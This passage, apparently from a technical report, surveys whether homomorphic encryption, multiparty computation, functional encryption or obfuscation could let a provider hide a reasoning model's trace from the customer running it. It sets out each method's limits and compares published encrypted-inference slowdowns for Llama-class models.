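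The smaller model would be exposed as well. In the FHE systems described here, the machine doing the computing holds the weights unencrypted. That machine is the provider's server in the research, but in this case it would be the customer's computer. The provider could encrypt the weights too, but every multiplication by a weight would then involve two ciphertexts, which Park and colleagues say takes much more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number.

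If the client holds the key instead, it can decrypt the trace. In most FHE research the client does hold the key, because the aim is to hide its prompt from the provider. If a reasoning model ran this way on the provider's server, the client could read the trace but the provider couldn't. To keep the trace secret from the client, the provider would have to withhold the encrypted trace. The provider also couldn't check whether the model had copied its reasoning into the answer, because the answer would be encrypted too.

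MPC avoids having a single key holder. For example, the number 7 can be split into the shares 52 and 55, and the last two digits of their sum, 107, give back the 7. Each share alone is a random number. The provider could send the company one share of every number in the trace and keep the other. The two parties would then compute together, and the provider would send only its share of the answer. In principle, the company never sees the trace and the provider never sees the accounts.

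This arrangement needs the provider to take part in every step, unlike a sealed program on the company's computer. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that most assume "semi-honest" participants, who may study what they receive but follow the protocol. A device owner who wants the trace has a strong reason to cheat, and protecting against cheating adds considerable overhead. The provider also couldn't check the answer for copied reasoning, just as it couldn't if the client held an FHE key.

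### Revealing only the answer

To let the client work alone and see the answer but not the trace, the provider would need functional encryption or obfuscation. With functional encryption, it would give the client a special key, sk_f, for the function f, "continue from this trace and output only the answer":

Dec(sk_f, Enc(trace)) = f(trace)

The practical schemes handle much simpler functions. Inner-product schemes, for example, let the key holder multiply each hidden number by a known one and add up the results. A layer's multiplication by its weights consists of such sums. Attention, the step in which a transformer relates tokens to one another, also multiplies hidden numbers by other hidden numbers. Trivedi (2026) points out in *Engineering Secure AI Systems with Lattice-Based Cryptography and Large Language Models* that these schemes cannot compute attention.

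Inner-product schemes also reveal each intermediate result. Suppose the hidden numbers are 3 and 4, and the client has one key for their sum and one for their difference. It learns 7 and −1, which is enough to work out both numbers. Trivedi notes that a machine with enough independent keys can reconstruct a model's internal state exactly, without breaking the encryption. Running an ordinary layer could require thousands of such keys. They would take up as much as 4 tebibytes per attention layer, though a less secure variant could reduce this about a thousandfold.

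With obfuscation, the provider would put the decryption key and the smaller model into one scrambled program. The strongest goal is a "virtual black box", a program whose code reveals nothing beyond what someone could learn by running it and looking at its outputs. Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program (full version in Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*).

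The main idea uses two programs that share the secret numbers a and b:

- Program C returns b if its input is a, and otherwise returns 0.
- Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b.

Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can run D with C's code as input and get 1. If C were replaced by a program that always returns 0, D would return 0. Someone who can only send inputs to C and D can't tell these cases apart without guessing a secret number, so the scrambled code always reveals something that the programs' outputs don't.

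The proof rules out a general method with this guarantee, but it doesn't show that a particular language model is impossible to obfuscate. Cryptographers have turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. This doesn't directly guarantee that a key stays hidden, but *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof by Goldwasser and Rothblum that any efficient method meeting this goal hides as much as any other efficient method could.

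The same paper describes how successive constructions have reduced the size of obfuscated programs. In one early line of constructions, the obfuscated program's size grew as s^10.92, where s measures the original's size, and later as s⁵. At s⁵, a program of size 1,000 grows to around 10¹⁵. In some newer constructions, the obfuscated program's size grows only slightly faster than the combined size of the original program and an accompanying proof. These are theoretical results, and nobody appears to have obfuscated a working language model this way.

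Even perfect obfuscation would let the owner copy the program and run it as often as they liked, because software alone can't enforce a limit on attempts.

### What encrypted inference costs

The baseline for comparison is ordinary inference on an unprotected GPU, which, when generating one token at a time, has to read all of the model's weights from memory for each token. At the memory speeds listed in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reading the roughly 16 GB of weights in Llama-3-8B takes about 8 milliseconds on Nvidia's A100 and 5 on the newer H100. An H100 can process a 128-token input in about the same time. Real software is somewhat slower, so the slowdowns below are rough upper estimates.

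The last three rows are older MPC systems whose results Das and colleagues compiled. BumbleBee also uses homomorphic encryption.

| System | Model | Hardware | Time | Data exchanged during the computation | Slowdown against one unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TurboFHE* | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 s for a 128-token input | None | 20,000 times |
| *TurboFHE* | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 s for the same input | None | 5,000 times |
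| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366.4 s for a 128-token input | None | 76,000 times |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 s per output token | None | 2,500 times |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 97 s per output token | None | 12,000 times |
| *ROSETTA* | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 311 s per output token | None | 40,000 times |
| SIGMA | 7 to 13 billion parameters | GPUs | 23 to 38 s per token | 12 to 19 GB, plus 255 to 419 GB of keys prepared in advance | 3,000 times |
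| PUMA | LLaMA-7B | Three parties on a fast local network | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB | 25,000 times |
| BumbleBee | LLaMA-7B | CPUs | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB | 130,000 times |

The MPC systems are compared with one A100, so some of the slowdown comes from different hardware. The systems with eight GPUs look better than they should, because the baseline has only one. Park and colleagues also encrypt only the last 128 of 4,096 input tokens, assuming the rest isn't sensitive.

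Published times can also disagree for the same system. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues) measured *Cachemir* at 8.16 minutes per token, about five times the 1.61 minutes that *Cachemir*'s own paper reports for the same type of GPU. Three researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the system probably doesn't explain the difference. Das and colleagues checked 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results can be compared directly. The overall scale of the slowdown is less uncertain. Das and colleagues put it at three to five orders of magnitude, and *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) estimates about four for homomorphic encryption. Trusted hardware can slow computation by as little as a few percent on a well-configured server.

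Speeds are improving quickly. A 2025 system that Park and colleagues cite took 295 seconds to process 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B on eight H100s, nearly 12 times as long as *TurboFHE* on the same number of H100s. *EncFormer* (2026), which combines FHE with MPC, exchanges between 1.4 and 30.4 times less data in its MPC steps than earlier combined systems. But Das and colleagues found that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. They project that a model with 70 billion parameters would take from about two minutes to several hours per token.

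Such speeds are a particular problem for reasoning models because they write so much before answering. At 97 seconds per token, a 12,000-token trace would take almost two weeks, compared with four minutes at an ordinary 50 tokens per second. With PUMA, the parties would exchange about 25 terabytes to produce the trace.

Most of this research protects the user's input, the provider's weights or both. Fan and colleagues protect only the prompt and treat the weights as public. No published proposal appears to use any of the four tools to hide a trace from the customer. Recent work on traces mostly concerns making readable traces less useful for distillation, as in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026).
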